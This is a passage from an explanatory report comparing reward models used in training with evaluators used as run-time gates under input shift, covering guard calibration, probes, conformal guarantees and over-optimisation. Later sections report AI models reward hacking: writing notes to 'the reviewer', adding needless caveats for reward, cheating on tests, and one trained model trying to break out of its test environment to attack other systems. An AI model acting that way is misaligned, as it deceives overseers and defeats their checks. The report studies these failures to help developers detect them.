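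Agnihotri and Kapoor found a smaller error of the same kind. They calibrated an AI judge on 1,024 labelled answers that other models had written to mathematics problems. On a new policy's answers, the judge's ECE was 7.4 points. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, when the true figure was 0.17.

### Guard classifiers and other writers

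Guard classifiers are often overconfident too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 points for judging prompts and 11.4 for judging responses. Several models assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their decisions. WildGuard, the best calibrated on prompts, had an ECE of 4 points on one dataset and 34 on another.

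Calibration also changed with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 6 points on answers from Qwen and 39 on answers from Zephyr, another open chat model. A developer who replaces the chat model but keeps the guard may therefore need to recheck the guard's calibration, even if users keep asking the same questions.

More recent guards do somewhat better, but a guard that ranks texts well can still be poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared guards on benchmarks held out of their own guard's training. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its ECE was 13.8 points and it made many mistakes with over 90% confidence. The team's own guard ranked slightly less well but had an ECE of 8.8 points. Most guards are trained only to predict the label, whereas this one compares how well the labels "safe"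 and "unsafe" each account for all the words in a text. Lek and colleagues argue that predicting only the label encourages a guard to react to a few alarming words.

### Longer inputs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes those numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on short prompts and on prompts of up to a million tokens that were padded with ordinary code.

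| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful missed, short | Harmful missed, long | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average in a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The averaging probes missed harmful requests in very long prompts because the much larger amount of harmless code swamped the signal. The probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens instead flagged harmless prompts, because a few tokens among hundreds of thousands will usually look suspicious by chance. All these probes performed similarly on short prompts, so developers who tested only on short prompts would not have seen either failure.

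Averaging over a short, moving window avoided both problems without any long prompts in training. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. In both cases, Kramár and colleagues knew which change to prepare for. Using a full language model as the classifier wasn't reliable either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of harmful short prompts and 55% of long ones.

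### Least reliable where it is needed

These measurements strengthen the case that a run-time evaluator fails worse than a training-time one. Developers add a gate to catch the policy's mistakes, which are most common on hard or unfamiliar inputs. The evaluator also makes more mistakes on those inputs, and its confidence often doesn't fall enough to reflect them. A gate can catch nearly every error on everyday questions, where there are few, and still miss many on the nurses' questions.

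Training is less affected by an evaluator's overconfidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor's training method uses each answer's score minus the average score for the same prompt, so an overestimate shared by all the answers cancels out. Their judge was overconfident on the hard problems, yet training on those problems still raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 74.1%. Training with the correct answers raised it to 75.3%, but the difference was within the noise. A gate with a fixed cutoff uses the score directly, so the overestimate does not cancel out.

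A run-time system can abstain when an unfamiliar question lowers its evaluator's confidence. A policy that was trained with an evaluator but runs without one can abstain only if it has learned to decline.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show abstention working well. They gave three commercial models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and asked them to identify what the user wanted from a fixed list. A gate accepted answers with at least 90% confidence and passed the rest to a person. For example, OpenAI's model correctly identified what the user wanted from "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30%, so the gate accepted only the English answer.

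Across all the languages and models, no more than 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 3.6% to 5.1% in English. But people had to handle many more requests, so for most users the failure meant a delay. With OpenAI's model, the gate accepted 59% of requests in English but only 27% in Javanese. In Swahili, it sent 32% of all requests to a person even though the model's answer was right, compared with 22% in English. Translating requests into English first almost closed this gap at the 90% cutoff.

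However, abstention relies on the same confidence that the shift may have distorted. Suppose 30 of 100 answers to nurses are wrong, and the gate withholds 30 answers. If its confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong, it will withhold about 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones. About 21 of the 70 answers the nurses receive will then be wrong, which is still 30%, so the gate has only made the system less useful.

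Real evaluators usually fall between these extremes. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that choose among fixed options, using matched questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A confidence cutoff that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The cutoff still helped, because accuracy without it was around 90% in English and about 8 points lower in Tamil.

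How closely confidence tracks accuracy depends on the task. Du and colleagues found that judgments of a text's topic held up well in translation, but judgments of what it implies or whether it is toxic did not. On safety questions, accuracy fell by 4.3 points but confidence by only 1.3. Yao and colleagues saw a similar contrast between tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, up to 29% of the answers that passed the 90% gate were wrong, with the worst result in Urdu. Checking whether a web page supports a claim is a similar task, so the citation assistant's error rate is probably higher than the low rates on voice commands.

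Escalating to a stronger evaluator can help when the first one is unsure. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts from their probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. But a prompt is escalated only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain range, so an averaging probe that gives a long harmful prompt a very low score would classify it as harmless without escalating it.

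A developer can also use a second model to estimate whether the first evaluator is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained such models for three guard classifiers and tested each on datasets it had not seen. The models ranked the guards' decisions usefully, with an AUROC of up to 78%, but even the best had an ECE of about 21 points. A developer could hold the error rate to 10% by keeping only the top-ranked 24% to 36% of decisions. But Faulkner and colleagues found that cutoff using the correct labels for the test data, which a developer facing a new kind of input doesn't have.

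A bad cutoff can make an otherwise good evaluator give wrong answers. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that decides when a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from between 10 and 14 points to 81. Its accuracy was 14% with the original cutoff and 87% with one chosen for the new data. The probe's scores were still informative, but choosing the new cutoff required labelled examples from the new setting.

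Such labels only partly undo the effects of the shift. Du and colleagues restored accuracy in other languages to about 95% with 500 labelled examples per language. But the share of questions the models answered without help then fell to 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English, because their confidence had also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends a separate cutoff for each language, but notes that the system must first identify the language, which is harder for languages with little data. The citation assistant would likewise have to recognise a medical question before applying a medical cutoff.

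### What detectors and statistical guarantees cover

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly, so that the system can abstain whatever the evaluator's confidence. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector that uses only the reward model's scores for the two responses:

−log [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

The method uses low scores as a sign that an input is unlike the training data. Its AUROC was 73% for translated responses and only 63% for translated prompts. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group (familiar or translated) correctly, the method misclassified about 71% of the other.

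The detector also worked better on text that the researchers had corrupted more heavily. The reward model was most overconfident about lightly corrupted responses, so the detector was weakest where it was most needed. More sophisticated detectors may do better, but developers can guarantee only how often a detector raises a false alarm on familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on what those inputs look like. The evaluator can also judge an unfamiliar input correctly, so a sensitive detector withholds some good answers too.

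Conformal methods can guarantee a limit on how often bad answers get through, even if the evaluator is poorly calibrated. Suppose developers collect 99 known bad answers, sort them by the evaluator's score and set the gate's cutoff at the 95th-lowest score. If the next bad answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the order. Only five of those places are above the cutoff, so the answer has at most a 5% chance of getting through. If the evaluator is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the gate blocks more good answers.

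The argument depends on the new answer being exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 answers is equally likely. A shift in the inputs breaks this assumption. If bad answers about medicines cite more references than bad answers to everyday questions, half of them might score above the cutoff, and the 5% figure no longer applies. Developers who know how the mix of inputs has changed can reweight the old examples, but only if those include examples of the new kind.

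*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its method loses its guarantee when the data shift between calibration and testing. The method still performed fairly well when the language changed, with an expected calibration error of 8 points compared with 14 for the model's own token probabilities. A method can still work without its guarantee, but developers need test results to know whether it does.

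Even without any shift, the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 5% of the bad answers in normal use concern medicines, every one of them could pass the gate without breaking the 5% limit. The limit also does not apply to the share of delivered answers that are bad, so when the policy makes more mistakes, more of them reach users even if the gate stops the same proportion.

Developers can seek a separate guarantee for each group of inputs, but each group needs its own labels. Yao and colleagues tried to certify a cutoff for each language that would keep errors among accepted answers within a set limit. For two of the three models, they succeeded in more than half of their trials, but only with at least 300 labelled requests per language. For the third model, they never reached that success rate.

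## Experiments that use evaluators in both places

Some experiments use the same evaluator, or closely related ones, both in training and at run time. They compare the two placements more directly than separate tests of trained policies and run-time evaluators can. Their results disagree, partly because the researchers changed different things. In some experiments only the responses shifted, in others the prompts shifted too, and in one the main change was the model the evaluator was built from.

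### Familiar prompts

Gao and colleagues made a comparison in 2022 that several later studies build on. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, fitted other reward models to its labels, and then optimised policies against those models with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The prompts didn't shift, so only the responses could become unfamiliar.

Best-of-n raised the gold score with a smaller shift away from the starting policy than reinforcement learning needed, but it also began to over-optimise at a smaller shift. Reinforcement learning probably needs a larger shift because it also changes answers in ways that don't affect the score. The relationship between the reward model's score and the gold score was similar for both methods. So on familiar prompts, two systems that raise the reward model's score equally high should produce answers of about the same true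 quality.

For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the shift in nats, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain is largest when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. Between those two points, d grows by a factor of e, so a developer who trains until the shift is e², or about 7.4, times its size at the peak loses the entire gain. Adding a penalty for drift let the policy reach a higher reward-model score at a given shift, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score.

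This problem also occurs without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The same curve fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

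Training may also miss some of the improvement an evaluator can provide. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies based on GLM4-9B, an open language model, and also used their reward models for best-of-n. Averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and programming, PPO produced a much smaller gain than best-of-n. During training, the reward model's score kept rising while results on the tests levelled off early.

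With the larger of two reward models and 16 responses per training prompt, PPO raised the average score on five tests from 50.7% to 53.6%. It raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.2% to 53.3%, but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 71.4% to 69.4%. With a fixed reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

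A comparison can unfairly favor best-of-n if the same score is used to pick the best draft and to judge the result, because that score never falls as n grows. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares the two methods for models that draw pictures, therefore uses a separate judge and human labels. It mentions an earlier test in which one score did both jobs, and reinforcement learning, drawing only a single picture, still matched or beat best-of-n. It also cites Wang and Ying, who tested the same image model, SD3.5-M, on prompts held out of training and found that the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank or reversed when n was large.

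### Unfamiliar prompts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They used the same reward model to train it with PPO and, separately, to pick the best of 16 summaries from the model before PPO training. They tested the systems on new Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using GPT-4 to compare each summary with a reference summary.

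Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by the trained policy and then the starting policy. All three did worse on news articles, by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%. People also agree less with each other about the news summaries, so Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may not have become any less reliable. They infer that best-of-16 got worse on news because the drafts it chose from were worse.

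The ranking was the same in a smaller experiment with another family of models, OPT. For the largest of five model sizes, best-of-n beat the trained policy under three ways of splitting the Reddit data into familiar and unfamiliar posts. These results favour run-time selection, but they come from a case where the evaluator still worked well on unfamiliar inputs. They don't show what happens when it starts to rank bad answers first.

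On a second task, following written instructions, the trained policy beat best-of-16 on familiar instructions and on both unfamiliar sets. All the systems lost about the same amount on the first unfamiliar set, a mix of public prompts. The second set was a larger change, with instructions that had several steps building on each other, and the trained policy lost much less on it than the other systems did. One would expect this if training had taught the policy a sound habit that carried over.

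Other explanations are possible. The trained policy was already ahead on familiar instructions, so the shift can't account for the whole ranking. Trained policies also tended to write longer answers, which a judge may favour regardless of quality. Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why the two tasks gave opposite rankings, but they noted that the training procedures were not identical. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether best-of-16 fell behind because the reward model misjudged the drafts or because none of the drafts was good.

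Training also made the summaries more alike. When the trained policy summarised the same post 16 times, its summaries varied much less in wording and meaning than the starting policy's. This leaves a run-time evaluator less to choose from if developers add one later. The trained policy's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, an effect that best-of-16 didn't have on the same measures. This is a mild case of training giving a policy a general habit that it applies to every input. Increasing the penalty for drift lowered both quality and variety.

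### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the subject the same but made the problems harder. They trained both the policies and the evaluators on solutions to levels 1 to 3 of MATH, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels, then tested them on 500 problems from all five. The main evaluators were process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

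The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a policy with 7 billion parameters, for two sources of training solutions. "Easy" means levels 1 to 3 and "hard" means levels 4 and 5.

| Reinforcement learning | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Repeated DPO, easy problems | 42.0 | 12.2 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
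| PPO, easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO, all problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

Training on easy problems alone most closely matches the case where the inputs change only after training. With the PRM800K solutions, PPO raised accuracy by 13.8 points on easy problems but only 1.9 on hard ones. In that run, a program checked the final answers against the correct ones, so the evaluator made few mistakes. Repeated DPO raised accuracy just as much on easy problems but not at all on hard ones. Much of what the policy learned therefore didn't carry over to hard problems, though a small model also has less room to improve on them.

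When PPO used all the problems, the process reward model had to score solutions to hard problems after being trained only on easy ones, so the shift occurred in training instead of at deployment. Accuracy on hard problems was then the highest in the table, so the evaluator's judgments were at least good enough to learn from. But the test has only about 260 hard problems, and the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is seven more correct answers.

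The same arrangement failed with a different training method. When Sun and colleagues ran repeated DPO on all the problems, using the MetaMath solutions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. The evaluator's errors can explain only part of this decline, because accuracy also fell, to 12.2%, when the researchers supplied the correct answers to hard problems.

At run time, Sun and colleagues mainly used weighted voting. The policy writes many solutions, and the system adds up the evaluator's scores for all solutions with the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, their total of 1.2 is higher than the 0.9 of a single solution that gives 15, so the system picks 12. Best-of-n would pick 15. Weighted voting is less exposed to the winner's curse than best-of-n because one overrated solution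 rarely decides the result.

Weighted voting beat both best-of-n and majority voting, and its advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions from a 34-billion-parameter policy, reranking reached 52.5% on the whole test. Majority voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for policies of that size trained on easy problems. Best-of-n did only about as well as majority voting, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it over-optimised a weak reward model.

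Sampling many solutions helped even without an evaluator. For the 7-billion-parameter policy trained on easy solutions, a majority vote among 16 solutions scored 31.6% with PRM800K and 38.6% with MetaMath. The best PPO results, which used a single solution, were 29.4% and 34.0%. So comparing reranking with training partly measures the value of extra attempts. The citation assistant couldn't easily use voting, because two good answers to a nurse's question rarely have identical wording.

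Programming problems show the evaluator's own contribution more clearly. Sun and colleagues trained a policy and an evaluator on introductory problems, then used best-of-16 on introductory, interview and competition problems. For the 34-billion-parameter models, the table shows the percentage of problems for which a solution passed every test.

| Problems | One solution | Best-of-16 | At least one of 16 is right |
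|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 21.0 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| Interview | 3.3 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Competition | 0.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

Selection helped at every level. Of the solvable problems, the evaluator picked a right solution on 68% at the introductory level, 58% at the interview level and 38% at the competition level (the third column divided by the fourth). The evaluator may become less reliable as problems get harder, but the competition figure is only three problems out of eight. For models with 7 billion parameters, the share was about half at every level.

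A change of subject can harm an evaluator's performance more than a change of difficulty. Hou and colleagues trained a process reward model with step-by-step labels for mathematics but only final labels for other subjects. The version with 9 billion parameters worked well on mathematics but was nearly useless for choosing answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It failed both with answers from GLM4-9B, whose family had supplied the training responses, and with answers from Llama 3, so the new subject seems to have mattered more than the model that wrote the answers. A version with 32 billion parameters didn't have this problem.

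### Whether the evaluator or the policy copes better

Sun and colleagues conclude from their reranking results that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than policies do. If that holds more widely, developers lose this advantage when they remove the evaluator after training. Lin and colleagues tested the idea by training a separate reward model and a DPO policy on the same preferences.

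A DPO-trained policy contains an implicit reward, which one can calculate from the probabilities it gives to an answer:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

As before, π₀ is the policy before this training, and β is a fixed positive number. The policy implicitly ranks answer A above answer B if training multiplied A's probability by a larger factor than B's. Lin and colleagues could therefore give the policy and the reward model the same pairs of answers and count how often each ranked them the same way people or GPT-4 had.

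The separate reward model and the policy's implicit reward were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the separate model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On shifted data it was ahead in over 90%, with an average advantage of 3 points and a maximum of 7. When both methods started from Gemma-2B and used a set of conversations with human preferences, each scored 70.8% on familiar data. On five other datasets, the separate reward model averaged 64.1% and the implicit reward 59.7%. With Gemma-7B, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate on the familiar conversations but 2 points less accurate on the other datasets.

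The separate reward model also did better when only the prompts or only the responses changed, with exceptions on some datasets, including two where the implicit reward was about a point ahead. But the separate model also lost much of its accuracy, scoring only 64.1% on a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment also measured only how a policy ranks answers, and a policy can rank unfamiliar answers badly but still write good ones.

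Lin and colleagues also measured the policy's answers after two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, in which they used either the separate reward model or the implicit reward to choose which of the policy's own answers to prefer. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. An evaluator that handles shifts better is therefore useful in training too, as long as developers keep it and use it on the new prompts.

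Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found a similar difference in simulated robots. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded behaviour without acting itself. Developers fit a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward of taking action a in state s, the robot's current situation. They then train a policy to choose actions with high predicted values. A new state corresponds to an unfamiliar prompt.

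To find out where the trained policies went wrong, the researchers compared the policies' actions with an expert's in three sets of states: the recorded states used in training, other states from the same recordings, and the states the policy reached when it acted by itself. They then let the policies continue learning through practice in six tasks. In many of these tasks, practice reduced errors in the third set but left errors in the recorded states unchanged. Errors in the third set also predicted performance best.

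Park and colleagues conclude that the policies had already learned about as much as they could on familiar states and failed mainly on new ones. In terms of the earlier loss expressions, most of the avoidable loss was carry-over loss. The value function, on the other hand, still had useful information about the new states. The researchers kept it frozen and used it at run time to adjust each action that the policy proposed:

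a ← a + β · ∇Q(s, a)

The gradient ∇Q is the rate at which the predicted value changes as the action changes, and β now sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the policy proposes a steering angle of 0.30 and the predicted value rises by 2 for each unit of extra steering. With β = 0.05, the system adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 and steers at 0.40. Another version keeps updating the policy's weights during use, guided by the same frozen value function. Across eight tasks, the two methods often improved substantially on the trained policy alone.

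This is good evidence that a run-time evaluator can repair some of a trained policy's failures on new inputs. But Park and colleagues fitted their value functions to real rewards from the simulator, so their evaluators' errors came from incomplete recordings rather than from rewarding something developers didn't want. If the citation assistant's evaluator overrates citations on a nurse's question, the same adjustment would add more citations.

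### Where the ranking reverses

The results on new states don't mean that run-time selection usually beats training. Park and colleagues also tested an equivalent of best-of-n, which samples several actions from a policy that imitates the recordings and picks the one with the highest predicted value. They compared it with a policy trained to increase the value predicted by the same function while staying close to the recorded behaviour.

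Over 16 combinations of task and value function, the trained policy scored higher in 13, run-time selection scored higher in one, and they tied in two. Some differences were small, but others were very large. On a walking task with recordings from agents that were only exploring, the trained policy scored 193 and selection scored 125. Best-of-n selection can only choose among actions sampled from the imitating policy, which limits the harm from a bad evaluator but also the benefit from a good one. Because these recordings contained few good actions, selection had little to choose from, while training could use the value function to reach actions that the imitating policy would rarely have sampled.

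The training method made as much difference as where the evaluator was used. When Park and colleagues instead trained the policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high predicted values, selection beat this method in nine of the 16 combinations and lost in six. They tuned every method separately for each setting, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

A shortage of good drafts can also make selection impractical for language models. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two methods on writing code that draws a picture. It estimates that an early version of the model would need between one million and 100 million attempts per picture to match later versions. It cites earlier work in mathematics where 100 to 1,000 attempts were enough. The estimate for pictures is very rough because it extends a fitted line far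 beyond the data. It also assumes the system always picks the best attempt, but a flawed evaluator would do worse.

*RewardBench 2* contains the closest test of whether one evaluator works both in training and at run time. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for both PPO and best-of-16, starting from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They built some of the reward models from Tulu models and trained them on prompts that PPO also used, so these matched the policy. They trained others on different prompts, or built them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was fine-tuned differently.

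| Reward models | Average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Three built from Llama Instruct | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Three made deliberately bad | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

The PPO scores are averages over nine tasks and the best-of-16 scores over seven, so one can compare rankings within each column but not the figures across a row. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the nine tasks.

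The three reward models built from Llama Instruct were the best at run-time selection. In training, they were worse than every matched model and hardly improved the starting policy. One of the deliberately bad reward models, with reversed preferences in its training data, did as well in PPO as the best of the three. Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker penalty for drift, and the gap between the Llama Instruct models and the matched models remained.

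The cleanest comparison involves three reward models trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, that differed only in the model they were built from. With best-of-16, the one built from Llama Instruct scored highest, at 54.7, against 53.0 and 53.6 for the two built from Tulu. After PPO, it scored lowest, at 56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3 for the Tulu ones.

Response shift is a likely explanation, since a reward model built from a different model may misjudge more of the new answers the policy produces during PPO. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models score answers from their own model family slightly higher, which could move a Tulu policy in an unhelpful direction. They tested neither explanation, so the cause is uncertain.

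The two reward models trained on other prompts showed no such reversal. They did worse than all nine matched models in PPO and worse than eight of the nine in best-of-16. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the prompts, because the two datasets also differ in their responses and size. The clear reversal comes from a mismatch between models, so it doesn't show that a change in users' questions would favour either placement.

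Among the nine matched reward models, performance in best-of-16 selection was almost unrelated to performance in training, with a correlation of about −0.1. The model that scored worst in best-of-16, at 48.0, produced one of the better trained policies, at 60.2. Training may be less sensitive to a reward model's random errors because they tend to cancel out over many prompts. But Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which hides any later decline from over-optimisation, and a developer who can't measure true quality wouldn't know when to stop training.

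The worst reward model ranked answers almost backwards, and it did harm both in training and at run time. It picked the right answer out of four only 6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. PPO training with this model reduced the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0, even at the best checkpoint. Best-of-16 sampling with the same model scored 20.8, far below any other result in that column.

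### Severe harms and deliberate gaming

Nearly all of these experiments measure average accuracy, average reward or how often a judge prefers an answer, which reveals little about rare and severe harms. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. A test with 500 questions has a 61% chance of producing no dangerous answers, and developers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would need over 20,000 questions per system to reliably distinguish this system from one that gives dangerous answers twice as often.

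Training with an evaluator and using one at run time may differ most on such answers. Best-of-16 can make them at most 16 times as likely, while training can make them more likely with no fixed limit. Two systems with the same average could therefore have very different worst cases. The studies also don't test a gate that can decline to answer, so they don't measure how many dangerous answers a gate would stop or how many good ones it would withhold.

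The policies also had little opportunity to game their evaluators deliberately. They wrote summaries, solved set problems or controlled simulated robots, and they couldn't rewrite a test or conceal what they had done. Agents with files and tools can do both, and the trained models in the number game did change the test. A reward-seeking policy may also behave well on a benchmark, which would make training appear safer than it is.

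The best-of-n experiments favour run-time evaluators in a similar way. Most of the language-model drafts came from policies that had not been trained against the evaluator that ranked them, so any exploits were accidental. Many commercial systems instead filter the output of a policy already trained against similar evaluators. Such a policy may have learned which errors those evaluators miss, so its drafts could contain many more of those errors than the starting policies' drafts did.

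## What developers can see of each failure

The researchers in these experiments could compare each answer with some measure of true quality. Developers rarely can once a product is in use, so a system may fail for a long time before they notice. How soon they notice depends partly on what they are trying to observe.

The exploit is a single output, such as an answer in which the citation assistant confidently cites a page that doesn't support it. The habit behind it is whatever makes such answers likely across many prompts. The effect on users is what happens as a result, such as a nurse giving a wrong dose. Developers can see one of these and miss the others. A bad citation in a log may be an accident or part of a pattern, and a hospital may notice a wrong dose without knowing that an AI system suggested it.

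| | During training | Trained policy in use | Run-time evaluator in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Every attempt, with its score | The answer, without a score | The answer, its score and any rejected drafts |
| Habit | Partly, if it spreads between training tasks | Only through tests on new prompts | In the evaluator's scores, which developers can probe |
| Effect on users | None yet | Complaints, ratings, expert checks | The same, but users never see good answers that a gate withholds |

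In the run-time system, the bias toward references is in the evaluator, because the policy never learned from its scores. This makes the bias fairly easy to test for, even without knowing the right answer. Developers can add five irrelevant references to a stored draft and score it again. If the score rises, the evaluator overrates references on that kind of question. To test a trained policy for the same bias, developers have to think of suitable questions, collect answers and check the references, and a reward-seeking policy may pass even if it has the bias.

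### What the training record contains

During reinforcement learning, developers can store every prompt, answer and score, then search them before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case where this worked. In February 2026, the company noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviours, and changed the training tasks.

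The model wrote the notes where no reviewer existed, so they revealed a habit as well as an exploit. But developers only catch such problems if they look for the signs and believe what they find. Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. When the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

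Developers might prefer to know about cheating before they pay for a training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict its onset, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's attempts are cheats. Their main experiments used programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The policy could write its own test function and earned full reward if its program passed either that function or the real tests.

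SimHack ignores the policy's weights. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a cheat or something else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities and then updates them, in simplified form, by

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens the policy's existing tendencies on a problem, while β lets a cheat on one problem change the probability of cheating on others. Both depend on the attempts just sampled, and Deng and colleagues estimated them from real training runs.

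The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same set-up. Both errors were zero for one set-up, probably because its runs never reached the onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. The share of cheats before training poorly predicted when cheating would take over.

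SimHack can't predict exploits that nobody knows how to detect. It needs labelled cheats from earlier runs, and if an unknown exploit also passed the tests used for labelling, the simulator would count it as a correct answer. The β term comes closest to measuring how a habit spreads, but Deng and colleagues drew the new runs' problems from the same pool as the earlier runs' problems. The term therefore covers only spread within that pool and gives no estimate of g, the share of novel prompts on which the trained policy uses the exploit.

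Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own tasks that were open to cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Counting cheats on the 80 tasks would have shown that something was wrong, but Anthropic had to test the model in other situations to learn that a habit of cheating could lead to such attacks.

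### What developers can watch without labels

A run-time evaluator scores every input from users, so developers can look for changes in its scores without checking any answers themselves. A trained policy working alone produces no such scores. Suppose the citation assistant's gate normally blocks 200 of 10,000 answers a day. Chance typically moves this number by about 14, so 300 blocked answers would stand out on the first day.

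An increase in the gate's block rate could mean that the policy is writing more bad answers or that the gate is blocking good ones. The gate may also be failing when the rate is steady. On very long prompts, one of Kramár and colleagues' probes raised so many false alarms that any operator would notice, but their averaging probes missed most harmful requests and would have logged unusually few alarms.

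Scores can rise as the evaluator gets worse, because of the winner's curse. Developers should investigate a shift in either direction, since anyone who watches only for falling scores would mistake the rise for an improvement.

Developers can also run a second evaluator and look for disagreements. If two evaluators each misjudge 10% of answers independently, they disagree on 18% and are both wrong on 1%. But if both have learned to overrate citations, they may misjudge the same 10% and never disagree. Adding evaluators trained on the same votes won't reveal this shared error. Developers can't detect a confidently wrong evaluator from these measures if its confidence, blocking rate and agreement with the second evaluator all stay normal.

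### How many labels it takes to notice a doubling

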